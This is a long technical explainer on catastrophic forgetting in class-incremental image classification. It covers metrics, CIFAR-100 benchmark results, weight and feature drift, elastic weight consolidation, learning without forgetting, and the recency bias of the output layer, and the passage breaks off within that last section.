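# Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Image Classification, and Why Retraining on All the Data Is Often Infeasible

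## What class-incremental learning is and what forgetting looks like

Class-incremental learning is the problem of teaching an image classifier new classes in stages, so that after each stage it can tell apart all the classes learned so far. Software for a wildlife camera might start with foxes and badgers and add otters and martens a year later, after which it must choose among all four. The easiest way to add the new animals is to continue training the existing network on the new photographs. The network then learns to recognize otters and martens, but its accuracy on foxes and badgers tends to drop sharply, often so far that it no longer labels any photograph as a fox. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

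Training on the photographs of all four animals together would prevent the forgetting. But this takes more computation with each added class and requires keeping the old photographs. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a survey that also includes a large set of new experiments, gives limited storage, privacy rules and the resources needed for retraining as the practical reasons to look for another method.

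The phenomenon is older than deep learning. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces its history to 1986. Learning something new makes many small changes to a network's weights, and Hinton and colleagues hoped that the effects of these changes on older knowledge would mostly cancel out. But when McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) trained simple networks on one set of data and then on a separate one, they found drastic forgetting of the first set after only a little training on the second. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because people forget far less under such conditions.

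During the 1990s, several groups looked for remedies in small networks, including rehearsing old data and keeping the internal representations of different items from overlapping. Current methods still use both ideas. In 2013, both Goodfellow and colleagues and Srivastava and colleagues showed the same forgetting in the deep networks then just becoming popular. The number of studies on forgetting has grown quickly since.

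### The classifier and its loss

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer but the last, turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers $\phi(x)$, the features. The output layer holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$ and uses it to compute a score for that class, the logit $o_k = w_k^\top \phi(x)$ (most networks also add a constant per class). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

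$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate classes, so a class can lose probability just because another class's logit has increased. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier predicts the first class.

Training uses a measure of how wrong an answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight in both parts of the network would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this on small batches of images, over many passes through the training set. An image that is in none of the batches has no influence on how the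 weights change, even if classifying it correctly depended on their previous values.

### Tasks, joint training and fine-tuning

In class-incremental learning, a network learns classes in groups, with one training session per group. A group of classes and its training images make up a task. Task $i$ has classes $C^i$ and labelled images $D^i$, and no class belongs to two tasks. During the session for task $t$, the learner can make many passes over $D^t$ but has no access to $D^1, \dots, D^{t-1}$, although some versions of the problem let it keep a few old images, called exemplars. After the session, the network has to classify test images from all the classes in $C^1, \dots, C^t$.

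Without that restriction, the natural thing to do after task $t$ would be joint training, which minimises the loss over everything so far. With $\theta$ for all the weights of the network:

$$L_{\text{joint}}(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \; \sum_{(x,y)\in D^i} \ell(x,y;\theta)}_{\text{earlier tasks}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_{(x,y)\in D^t} \ell(x,y;\theta)}_{\text{new task}}$$

Fine-tuning continues to train the existing network on the new task's images alone, so it keeps only the last term of the joint loss. At the tenth of ten equally large tasks, this leaves out nine tenths of the images. The only remaining information about the old classes is in the network's weights at the start of the session, and gradient descent can change those weights in any way that reduces the loss on the new images.

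### Three versions of the problem

How bad the result looks depends on what the network has to answer at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios and illustrates them with Split MNIST, a toy problem that divides the handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on).

In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task along with the image. If it is told that a picture of a 2 comes from the second task, it only has to choose between 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, the network isn't told the task, but the question is the same in every task, such as whether the digit is even or odd, so it doesn't need to know which pair the digit came from. In class-incremental learning, the network isn't told the task either, and it must identify which of the ten digits the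 picture shows. Van de Ven and colleagues write the three functions to be learned as $X \times C \to Y$, $X \to Y$ and $X \to C \times Y$, where $X$ is the set of images, $C$ the set of tasks and $Y$ the set of labels within a task. To learn the third function, the network must identify the task, at least implicitly, as well as the label within it.

Training a separate network for each task trivially prevents forgetting in task-incremental learning, because learning a new task leaves the earlier networks unchanged. This doesn't work by itself when the task is hidden at test time, because nothing indicates which network to use.

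The same study trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 400 units, on the five tasks one after another and without any protection against forgetting. The table sets its final accuracy, averaged over 20 runs, beside joint training and pure guessing. (The experiments paired the digits at random, so the domain-incremental question was really whether a digit was the first or second of its pair.)

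| Scenario | Decision about a picture of a 2 | Guessing | Fine-tuning | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 2 or 3? | 50% | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | even or odd? | 50% | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | which of the ten digits? | 10% | 19.9% | 98.2% |

The 19.9% is better understood as near-perfect accuracy on the last two digits and near-zero accuracy on the other eight, which would give about 20%, than as twice the guessing rate. The task-incremental figure is well above chance, so the same kind of training preserves something usable from earlier tasks when the network has to choose only among the digits in one task.

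### The running example: CIFAR-100 in ten tasks

Digits are easy to classify, so most papers test their methods on CIFAR-100, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. Masana and colleagues split it into ten tasks of ten classes and train a ResNet-32, a fairly small convolutional network, from random initial weights. They report the mean of ten runs of each experiment.

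Their main metric is average accuracy. Let $a_{t,k}$ be the accuracy on the test images of task $k$ after the network has learned task $t$, with all classes learned so far as possible answers. Then

$$A_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} a_{t,k}$$

When all tasks have the same number of classes and test images, this is the share of all test images so far that the network classifies correctly.

The network's accuracy is 80.7% after the first task. With plain fine-tuning, its average accuracy falls to 27.9% after task 3, 9.0% after task 9 and 7.9% after task 10. A very crude model gives similar figures. If the network always scored 80% on the ten newest classes and zero on all older ones, which number ninety by task 10, its average accuracy after task $t$ would be $80/t$ percent, or 26.7%, 8.9% and 8.0% after those three tasks.

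An average cannot prove that the errors fall this way, since 7.9% on each of the hundred classes would give the same average. Confusion matrices, which tally true classes against predicted ones, remove most of the doubt. In these, Masana and colleagues find a large bias towards the classes of the last task after fine-tuning.

Restricting the softmax during training to the current task's classes, which leaves the output weights of older classes unchanged, raises the baseline's final average accuracy from 7.9% to 10.1%. The ten task accuracies then add up to 101, and one task can contribute at most 100, so the network must still classify some images from older classes correctly. In the survey, this variant's task-incremental accuracy is 38.3%. If its accuracy on the newest task is about 80%, the nine older tasks average roughly 34%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes, which suggests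 that the network has lost much of what it learned about them but not all of it.

Joint training in the same set-up uses all the data so far at each stage, starting from the previous stage's network. It ends at 66.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points across the runs. A network of this size can therefore learn all hundred classes tolerably well, so lack of capacity does not explain the collapse. Fine-tuning ends about 58 points lower, at about an eighth of joint training's accuracy, and the methods in this field try to close that gap.

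*Class-Incremental Learning*, another survey, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), uses "average accuracy" for the mean of $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_{10}$ over all the stages. Its fine-tuning run, also with a ResNet-32 and ten tasks, has an average accuracy of 26.25% in this sense and a final accuracy of 9.09%. Both figures reflect the same forgetting. A model that scored 90% on the newest classes and zero on all the others would average 26.4% over the ten stages and end at 9%. A reader who compares 26% in one paper with 8% in another could easily mistake a difference in metric for an improvement.

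### Why a measure of forgetting can mislead

Average accuracy does not show where a loss comes from. The 2024 review by van de Ven and colleagues has an extreme example with two tasks. One network scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, another the reverse, and their averages are equal. The first has plasticity, the ability to learn something new, and no stability, the ability to keep what it learned; the second has stability and no plasticity. To separate such cases, researchers also compute a forgetting measure. For each earlier task it takes the best accuracy the network ever had on that task, subtracts the accuracy at the end, and averages the differences:

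$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{j \le k < T} a_{k,j} - a_{T,j}\right)$$

For the fine-tuning run on CIFAR-100, this is about 80 percentage points under the crude model, because accuracy on each old task peaks near 80% right after its own training session and ends near zero.

The forgetting measure comes from task-incremental learning, where the number of possible answers stays fixed, but in class-incremental learning that number grows with every task. The network chooses among ten classes after task 1 and among a hundred after task 10. An image of a leopard that was easy to tell from chairs and apples becomes harder to classify once tigers are added. Masana and colleagues point out that the measure wrongly counts this added difficulty as forgetting, and they rely on average accuracy instead. Even a classifier that guesses at random, and so has nothing to forget, would show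 the effect. Its accuracy on the first task's images falls nine points, from 10% among ten classes to 1% among a hundred. Later tasks start from a lower peak, so forgetting averaged over the first nine tasks is about two points.

The joint-training run gives a sense of the size of the error. It keeps every old image in the training set, yet its average accuracy falls from 80.7% on the first task to 66.3% at the end, a drop of about 14 points. If the first ten classes are about as hard as the others, the measure would report around 14 points of forgetting on them, even though the network never stopped training on them. Fine-tuning falls by 73 points over the same stretch, so roughly a fifth of its fall comes with having to choose among more classes, and the rest is damage that joint training avoids. The measure also gives a low forgetting score to a method that learns new tasks poorly, because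 its accuracy has little room to fall from a low peak.

This measure is still used. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026), which covers methods that keep no old images, reports it alongside average accuracy, and it is useful as a supplement. Comparison with joint training at the same stage is safer, because both networks then choose among the same number of classes.

Some classes with zero accuracy have evidently been forgotten more thoroughly than others, but accuracy can't measure the difference. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) examines 31 cases on CIFAR-100 in which accuracy on a class was exactly zero, and computes other metrics from the softmax probabilities. One of these metrics, the confusion margin, ranged from 0.32 to 0.50 across the middle half of the cases.

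### Whether the collapse persists

Image classifiers have improved a great deal since the ResNet-32 run of 2020, but the results of plain fine-tuning have not. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) reports that sequentially training all the weights of a ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, ends at 9.1% on CIFAR-100, no better than the 9.09% that Zhou and colleagues measured with a ResNet-32. When the newest task is one tenth of the test set, it can contribute at most ten points, and a competent network gets about nine of them. A better network scores higher on the newest classes but gains little on the earlier ones. With twenty tasks of five classes, the newest task can contribute at most five points, and Zhou and colleagues measure 4.83%.

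A large pretrained network can keep much of its accuracy with limited protection against forgetting. In *Dually Constrained Parameter Projection for Continual Learning*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) start from a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on the very large ImageNet-21K collection. They freeze its original weights and train only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA, with a new set for each task. Their sequential baseline has no other protection against forgetting, but its accuracy after ten CIFAR-100 tasks is still 79.4%, compared with 88.0% for joint training. The gap is wider on ImageNet-R, a harder set of 200 classes, where the baseline reaches 58.8% and joint training reaches 75.2%.

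This is an exception to the collapse, but it changes the problem somewhat, because a network with such pretraining already has most of the features it needs. Zhou and colleagues consider it unfair to compare such models directly with networks that learn from scratch, and Masana and colleagues leave pretraining out of their experiments for a similar reason. That objection matters little to someone who wants a working classifier, because a pretrained model is usually available and losing nine points is a much smaller problem than losing sixty.

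Large models also forget. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* reports that even a ViT-B/16 drops to 21.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after sequential training of all its weights. With the backbone (the feature extractor) frozen, the sequential baseline reaches 81.5% for the same transformer and 46.8% for the ResNet-50.

Freezing layers doesn't always prevent forgetting either. In a CIFAR-100 experiment, van de Ven and colleagues froze convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with far fewer classes, and trained only two hidden layers and the output layer. Class-incremental fine-tuning still ended at 7.7% accuracy, against 49.8% for joint training.

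## How training on new classes shifts weights and features

When training on foxes and badgers ends, the network's weights lie near a minimum of the loss on those two animals, so a small step in any direction leaves that loss about the same or raises it. Training on photographs of otters and martens then produces new gradients, and following them probably moves the weights away from the old minimum, as van de Ven and colleagues explain. Researchers call this movement weight drift.

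In joint training, whenever a step made the network worse at recognizing foxes, training on the fox photographs in later batches would correct the weights. Fine-tuning uses no fox photographs, so the weights can keep drifting until the loss on the new photographs stops falling.

### What a change in the weights costs

Let $\theta^*$ be the weights at the end of the old task and $\Delta$ the change that later training makes to them. A Taylor expansion approximates the old loss after the change:

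$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*+\Delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*) + g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the old loss at $\theta^*$, and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves upward in each direction. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the old loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

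Doubling a change quadruples the damage. The direction matters too, because even a large step costs little where the old loss is almost flat.

A network with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show the consequence. Suppose the two losses are

$$L_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[10(a-1)^2 + 0.1(b-1)^2\right], \qquad L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)^2$$

Training on the old task has brought the weights to $(1,1)$, where the old loss is zero. The old loss is a hundred times more sensitive to $a$ than to $b$. The gradient of the new loss is $(a+b,\; a+b)$, so gradient descent lowers both weights at the same rate and ends at $(0,0)$. The new loss there is zero, but the old loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(10+0.1) = 5.05$, almost all of it from the change in $a$.

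Every other point with $a+b=0$ fits the new data just as well. The best of them for the old task is about $(0.98, -0.98)$, where the old loss is only about 0.20. Reaching it changes $b$ but barely changes $a$.

| Final weights | New loss | Old loss | Distance from $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$: no new training | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0, 0)$: gradient descent on the new loss | 0 | 5.05 | 1.41 |
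| $(0.98, -0.98)$: best point for both | 0 | 0.20 | 1.98 |
| $(0.80, 0.80)$: equal penalty on moving either weight | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The best point is farther from the start than the point gradient descent finds, so the distance the weights move is a poor measure of forgetting. In the last row, training penalizes changes to both weights equally. A penalty strong enough to keep the old loss at 0.20 leaves nearly two thirds of the new loss in place.

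This small network can handle both tasks with a loss of 0.20. Gradient descent does not find that solution because the new data contain no information about which weight the old task needed. Joint training showed that the ResNet-32 also had enough capacity for all its CIFAR-100 tasks. The quadratic formula is exact in the example but only approximate in a real network, and it becomes less reliable the further the weights move.

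### Feature drift

Most weights in a deep network belong to the feature extractor, so weight drift also changes the features $\phi(x)$ that the network computes for an old image. This change, called feature drift, can make the network worse at recognizing foxes even if the fox's weight vector in the output layer stays the same, because the logit $w_{\text{fox}}^\top \phi(x)$ also depends on $\phi(x)$.

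Suppose fox photographs have features $(2,0)$ and badger photographs $(0,2)$, and the output layer reads the first number as the fox score and the second as the badger score. If later training swaps the two numbers, the classifier gets every photograph wrong, but the features still separate the animals, and swapping the output weights would restore its accuracy. If later training instead gives both animals the features $(1,1)$, no output layer can tell them apart. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar reordering of features to argue that a total loss of accuracy need not mean a loss of knowledge.

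Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, make this distinction for individual visual patterns, such as curvature or the colour yellow. They assume that a layer encodes each pattern $i$ as a direction $v_i$ in the space of its outputs, and that later training can rotate this direction or change its length. How cleanly the layer encodes the pattern depends on its overlap with the others:

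$$C_i = \frac{(v_i^\top v_i)^2}{\sum_j (v_i^\top v_j)^2}$$

Two equally strong patterns at right angles each have a value of 1. The value falls to 0.67 if they rotate to 45 degrees apart, and to 0.5 if they coincide. Later layers can't recover this loss. If a pattern's direction changes but its value stays at 1, adjusting the later layers fully restores the pattern.

Masip and colleagues also analyse a simplified model to find out when the damage is greatest. The direction representing a pattern that never occurs in the new images receives no gradient and stays where it was, although weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, can still make it fade. The damage is greatest when a pattern occurs in both tasks but has opposite meanings. For example, stripes might count in favour of one class in the old task and against one in the new. The model trains the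 directions directly, with the patterns known in advance, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how often each case arises in photographs.

### Protecting weights and protecting outputs

If drift causes forgetting, limiting drift should preserve accuracy. Two well-known methods that keep no old images test this prediction. Elastic weight consolidation restricts changes to important weights, while learning without forgetting restricts changes to the network's outputs.

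Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with a stiffness $F_i$ that reflects how much the old task depends on it. The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. For $F_i$ the method uses the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix,

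$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

where $x$ is an old image and $y$ a label drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. This measures how strongly the predictions respond to a small change in weight $i$. Near a minimum it matches the curvature of the loss, yet it requires only first derivatives. The learner computes it at the end of the old session, while the old images are still at hand, and afterwards needs just two numbers per weight.

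In the two-weight example, with stiffnesses of 10 and 0.1 and a small $\lambda$, training with this penalty brings the weights almost exactly to $(0.98, -0.98)$. The penalty is less exact in a real network, because the diagonal leaves out every interaction between weights. But Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that a large network has many equally good weight settings, so a solution for the new task probably exists close to the old one.

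They tested the method on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on all weights reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the next task properly, much as in the last row of the table. With the Fisher weighting, the network learned the new task and retained the old ones.

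Learning without forgetting (LwF), which Li and Hoiem proposed, uses distillation. The learner keeps a copy of the old network and runs each new photograph through it. An otter might come out as 70% badger and 30% fox. Neither answer is correct, but a network that must keep reproducing those proportions has to preserve some of what distinguishes badgers from foxes. The additional loss is

$$L_{\text{dis}} = -\sum_{k \in \text{old}} \pi_k^{\text{old}}(x)\,\log \pi_k(x), \qquad \pi_k(x) = \frac{e^{o_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{l \in \text{old}} e^{o_l(x)/T}}$$

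where $\pi_k^{\text{old}}$ comes from the saved copy and $\pi_k$ from the network in training. The temperature $T$ flattens the probabilities so that the smaller ones have more influence. At $T=2$, the probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier softmax example become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The weights may move any distance as long as these outputs stay the same, which is why Masana and colleagues regard this kind of constraint as less restrictive than a penalty on the weights.

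Their survey compares the methods on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, without exemplars. The figures below are for task-incremental learning, where errors between tasks can't obscure the effect of drift. Fine-tuning in this setting doesn't change the output weights of older classes.

| Average accuracy, task known | After 2 tasks | After 5 tasks | After 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 59.8% | 49.8% | 38.3% |
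| Elastic weight consolidation | 61.5% | 60.2% | 56.7% |
| Learning without forgetting | 72.0% | 76.7% | 76.6% |

Penalising weight changes adds 18 percentage points of accuracy after ten tasks, and distillation adds 38. Both results support the explanation that drift causes much of the forgetting. Distillation also does better across the survey, where the four weight-penalty methods end between 49.3% and 58.6% and the three distillation methods between 66.7% and 76.6%, though one of the three also uses a large set of extra images. Drift cannot be the whole problem, because EWC (a weight penalty) reaches only 13.1% and LwF (a distillation method) 30.2% when the network has to infer which task an image belongs to.

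LwF can still fail because it compares the network's outputs with the saved copy's only on new images. If these look very different from the old ones, the network can match the saved copy on all of them and still change its outputs for foxes. Masana and colleagues report that the method becomes much less effective when the kind of image changes a lot between tasks.

Methods that protect old knowledge can also make new classes harder to learn. Davari and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, a large general collection, and then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers. A strong EWC penalty preserved ImageNet performance best, but the network then reached only 42.1% accuracy on scenes and 38.3% on birds right after learning them, compared with 56.9% and 54.5% for fine-tuning. LwF matched fine-tuning on scenes, at 57.6%, but reached only 43.1% on birds.

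### What later work corrected in elastic weight consolidation

Some of the gap between the two methods may come from poor estimates of importance. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not specify how to compute the Fisher information, so programmers have done it in different ways. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five of them on CIFAR-10, with the classes split into five tasks of two and the task known. Accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the exact calculation and 83.3% to 84.6% with the approximations. The choice of version therefore mattered far less than having the penalty at all. But the best $\lambda$ can differ by orders of magnitude between versions, so a value copied from another paper may be badly wrong.

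Liu and Chang (2026) point out in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* that many implementations of the method underestimate the importance of weights behind confident answers. These implementations use only the gradient for the correct label, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A well-trained network may give the correct class a probability of 0.99. Squaring the difference gives 0.0001, so the method treats the weights that produced this answer as unimportant and does little to protect what the network learned best.

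For a choice between two classes, the exact curvature with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, or 0.0099 at the same confidence, so the shortcut understates it about a hundredfold. Even the exact value is small because tiny changes barely affect a confident network, but a whole training session can make large changes. The estimates shrink by different factors because the images that the network classifies most confidently contribute least, so raising $\lambda$ can't fully compensate.

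Liu and Chang's remedy is to reverse the sign of all logits while computing importance. In a two-class problem, this changes a probability of 0.99 for the correct class to 0.01, and its squared difference from 1 rises from 0.0001 to 0.98. On CIFAR-100 split into ten equal tasks, with the task unknown, final accuracy increases from 10.6% to 29.4%. The method also helps a model that answers questions about images. After training on at most three further datasets, the model had lost 91% of its gain on one visual reasoning dataset with standard EWC and 27% with the corrected version. It learned each new dataset almost equally well with either version.

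The same study examines Memory Aware Synapses, a related method that measures a weight's importance by how much it affects the size of the outputs. This method avoids the vanishing estimates but overprotects weights that contribute to large negative logits, even though those logits hardly affect the probabilities. It reaches 23.4% on the CIFAR-100 test.

These results suggest that a weight penalty can do better than the survey's 56.7%, although the setting is different, so they don't directly revise that figure. They also don't confirm the second-order formula, because with the signs reversed, the importance values no longer estimate the curvature of the old loss. Instead, they roughly measure which weights support the correct answers, which appears to be more useful over the distances that weights actually move.

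### Which layers change

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found that training on new classes substantially changed the layers nearest the output, while those nearest the input remained stable. They trained several kinds of network on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each task, and used a similarity score to compare each layer's outputs before and after the second session.

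Because a layer can change without causing forgetting, further experiments tested the effects of freezing and resetting layers. Freezing the lowest layers during the second session had little effect on how well the network learned the new classes, so those layers barely needed to change. Resetting the highest layers, excluding the output layer, to their earlier values after the session recovered much more of the old task's accuracy than resetting the lowest ones. EWC and replay of old images both reduced the change mainly in these higher layers.

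More recently, Si and Qin (2026) found a similar pattern in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*. They tracked the features of a fixed set of images through a sequence of tasks. The features drifted most in the later stages of convolutional networks, though the coarse organisation of the classes persisted. Holding old features in place during replay made the networks worse at learning subsequent tasks, so some of the drift is necessary for learning.

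Nor does drift in the later layers always cause forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues give an example of a method that tolerates arbitrarily large changes there. What matters is whether the changes affect the old images, and this depends on how similar the tasks are. In a simplified version of their networks, with the feature extractor frozen, one training step changes the logits of an old image $x$ by

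$$\Delta o(x) = -\eta \sum_{x' \in \text{new}} \left(\phi(x)^\top \phi(x')\right)\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o(x')}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the new images have features at right angles to those of $x$, the products are zero and the old logits stay put. If the new task is identical to the old one, the logits change but in a helpful direction. Forgetting should therefore be worst at intermediate similarity, and the experiments bore this out. Animals and vehicles may interfere with each other less than foxes and otters do, provided that the network has learned to represent them differently.

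### Whether the old features survive

The drop in accuracy could come from features that no longer separate the old classes or from an output layer that no longer fits them. Davari and colleagues distinguish the two with a linear probe. They freeze the feature extractor, train a new output layer on the old task's images and measure its test accuracy. If this accuracy falls after the network trains on later tasks, that indicates damage to the features.

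On several sequences, including CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, the probe's accuracy fell much less than that of the network's own output layer. Davari and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning often does little harm to the features. According to *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026), this finding led to several methods that focus on changing the classifier. The probe serves only as a measurement, because training it requires the old images, which are unavailable during fine-tuning.

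Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, repeated such experiments and reached a different conclusion. They point out that a probe often does fairly well on a task before the network has trained on it, because earlier tasks have already taught the network useful features. They therefore measure how much of the improvement from a task's own training session later disappears:

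$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{\text{accuracy just after the task} - \text{accuracy later}}{\text{accuracy just after the task} - \text{accuracy just before it}}$$

Suppose the probe scores 70% before the task, 85% right after it and 71% several tasks later. The features have then lost 14 of the 15 points the task added, though that drop may look moderate next to the collapse of the network's own outputs. In the main experiment, which used 19 tasks of five classes each from MiniImageNet, the features lost nearly all of what each task had added, except for the first few tasks.

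To find out why, Hess and colleagues retrained the network on the same sequence with one task left out, so that it could learn nothing specific to that task. Immediately after the task's session, the original network's probe accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points higher than the retrained network's. By the end of the sequence, the advantage had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, too little to establish a clear difference. Even for the first tasks, then, most of the knowledge that survived was general and could also be learned from the other tasks.

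The two groups largely agree on the measurements. The old features remain useful, as Davari and colleagues found, but much of that usefulness doesn't come from what the network learned on the old task. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) repeated the probe experiment on CIFAR-100 and got the same result as Hess and colleagues. Probe accuracy on the fifth task soon fell back to where it had been before the network trained on that task.

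This loss also hinders future learning. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the fine-tuned network after every task and combined the features of all the copies for comparison. On a task that none of the copies had trained on, the combination beat a randomly initialised network by 36.5 points, while the final fine-tuned network beat it by 24.9. The margin was 32.1 points for LwF and 25.9 for Memory Aware Synapses. Of these two methods, only LwF retained a measurable amount of task-specific information, and it learned new tasks nearly as well as fine-tuning. This agrees with the better results of distillation in the survey, although Hess and colleagues did not test EWC or its corrected version.

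### Which images the network forgets first

Within a class, the network forgets unusual images faster than typical ones. Kozal and colleagues rate each training image by its memorization score, which is the average probability that networks give to the correct label when the image is in their training set, minus the average when it isn't. An ordinary photograph of a fox scores near zero, because networks can learn to classify it from the other fox images. A fox in an odd pose or with an incorrect label can score near one. Kozal and colleagues estimated the scores from 250 networks trained on random halves of the data, then tracked the images scoring above 0.25 as a network learned CIFAR-100 in ten tasks.

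With a small store of 500 old images for replay, accuracy on the high-scoring images started near 100% and dropped steeply over the next two tasks. It then declined at about the same rate as accuracy on ordinary test images. With LwF, accuracy on the high-scoring images also fell sharply, though not immediately to zero. It stayed high when the network could train on all the old images, so the network could still classify these unusual cases correctly as long as it kept training on them.

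A likely reason is that the network relearns general features such as fur and ears in later tasks, but rarely the details of one odd photograph. The evidence is indirect, however, because Kozal and colleagues calculated the memorization scores from training on the whole dataset at once. A network may not memorize the same images when the classes arrive in stages, and a linear probe could in fact classify many high-scoring images using features learned from other tasks.

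### Forgetting as inconsistency

All of these measurements start from accuracy on old data. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, propose a definition that doesn't depend on accuracy or on a division into tasks. If a learner trains on labels drawn from its own predictions, it receives no new information, so its predictions should stay the same on average. If they don't, the learner has lost information.

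Suppose, for example, that a learner starts out considering every bias of a coin equally likely and sees two heads and one tail. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.6 for heads. Another head would raise this to 0.667, and a tail would lower it to 0.5. Weighted by the learner's own probabilities, the average is $0.6 \times 0.667 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, which equals the current prediction, so the learner forgets nothing. A logistic model that starts at 0.6 and takes one gradient step of size 1 moves to 0.691 after a head or 0.452 after a tail. With the same weights, these average to 0.595, and the difference of 0.005 counts as forgetting.

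For the general case, let $q$ be the learner's predictions about future data and $q_k^*$ its average predictions after $k$ updates on data simulated in this way. The propensity to forget at time $t$ is

$$\Gamma_k(t) = D\left(q \,\|\, q_k^*\right)$$

where $D$ is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian learning has a value of zero, even though its parameters change with each observation. Weight drift is therefore not the same thing as forgetting, which fits the two-weight example, where the larger movement did less harm.

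In a small class-incremental experiment, the measure jumped when the classes changed. But it was also above zero for networks trained on data that never changed, and in regression tests training was most efficient when the measure was moderate. It describes how well an update rule preserves a learner's existing predictions, whether or not they are correct, so accuracy is still needed to find out how many foxes the camera still recognizes.

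## Why the output layer comes to favour the newest classes

Training on new classes alone would reduce accuracy on the old ones even if the feature extractor never changed. If otters are a new class and foxes and badgers are old ones, each otter photograph raises the otter score and lowers the fox and badger scores, and there are no fox or badger photographs to reverse the effect. The classifier develops a recency bias, a tendency to assign images to the classes it learned last.

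### How one training step shifts the scores

For an image of class $y$, inserting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

$$\ell = \log \sum_j e^{o_j} - o_y$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to the logit $o_k$ is the probability $p_k$. The second term contributes $-1$ if $k$ is the correct class and nothing otherwise, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_k} = p_k - y_k$$

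where $y_k$ is the label, as before. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient. On an otter photograph, the fox's label is 0 and its probability is above 0, so the fox's score goes down. On a fox photograph the gradient would be $p_{\text{fox}} - 1$, which is negative, and the score would go back up.

Suppose the network's logits for its first otter photograph are 2 for fox, 1 for badger and 0 for otter. The last two columns of the table assume that the step size is 1, the feature vector has length 1 and only the output layer changes.

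| Class | Logit | Probability | Label | Gradient | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.665 | 1.335 | 0.452 |
| Badger | 1 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.755 | 0.253 |
| Otter | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | −0.910 | 0.910 | 0.295 |

The gradients on the three logits add up to zero, so the otter's logit rises by exactly as much as the two old logits fall in total. The fox's logit falls further than the other old one because the network had mistaken the otter for a fox. As the old classes' probabilities shrink, the gradients on their logits shrink too, but they never reach zero.

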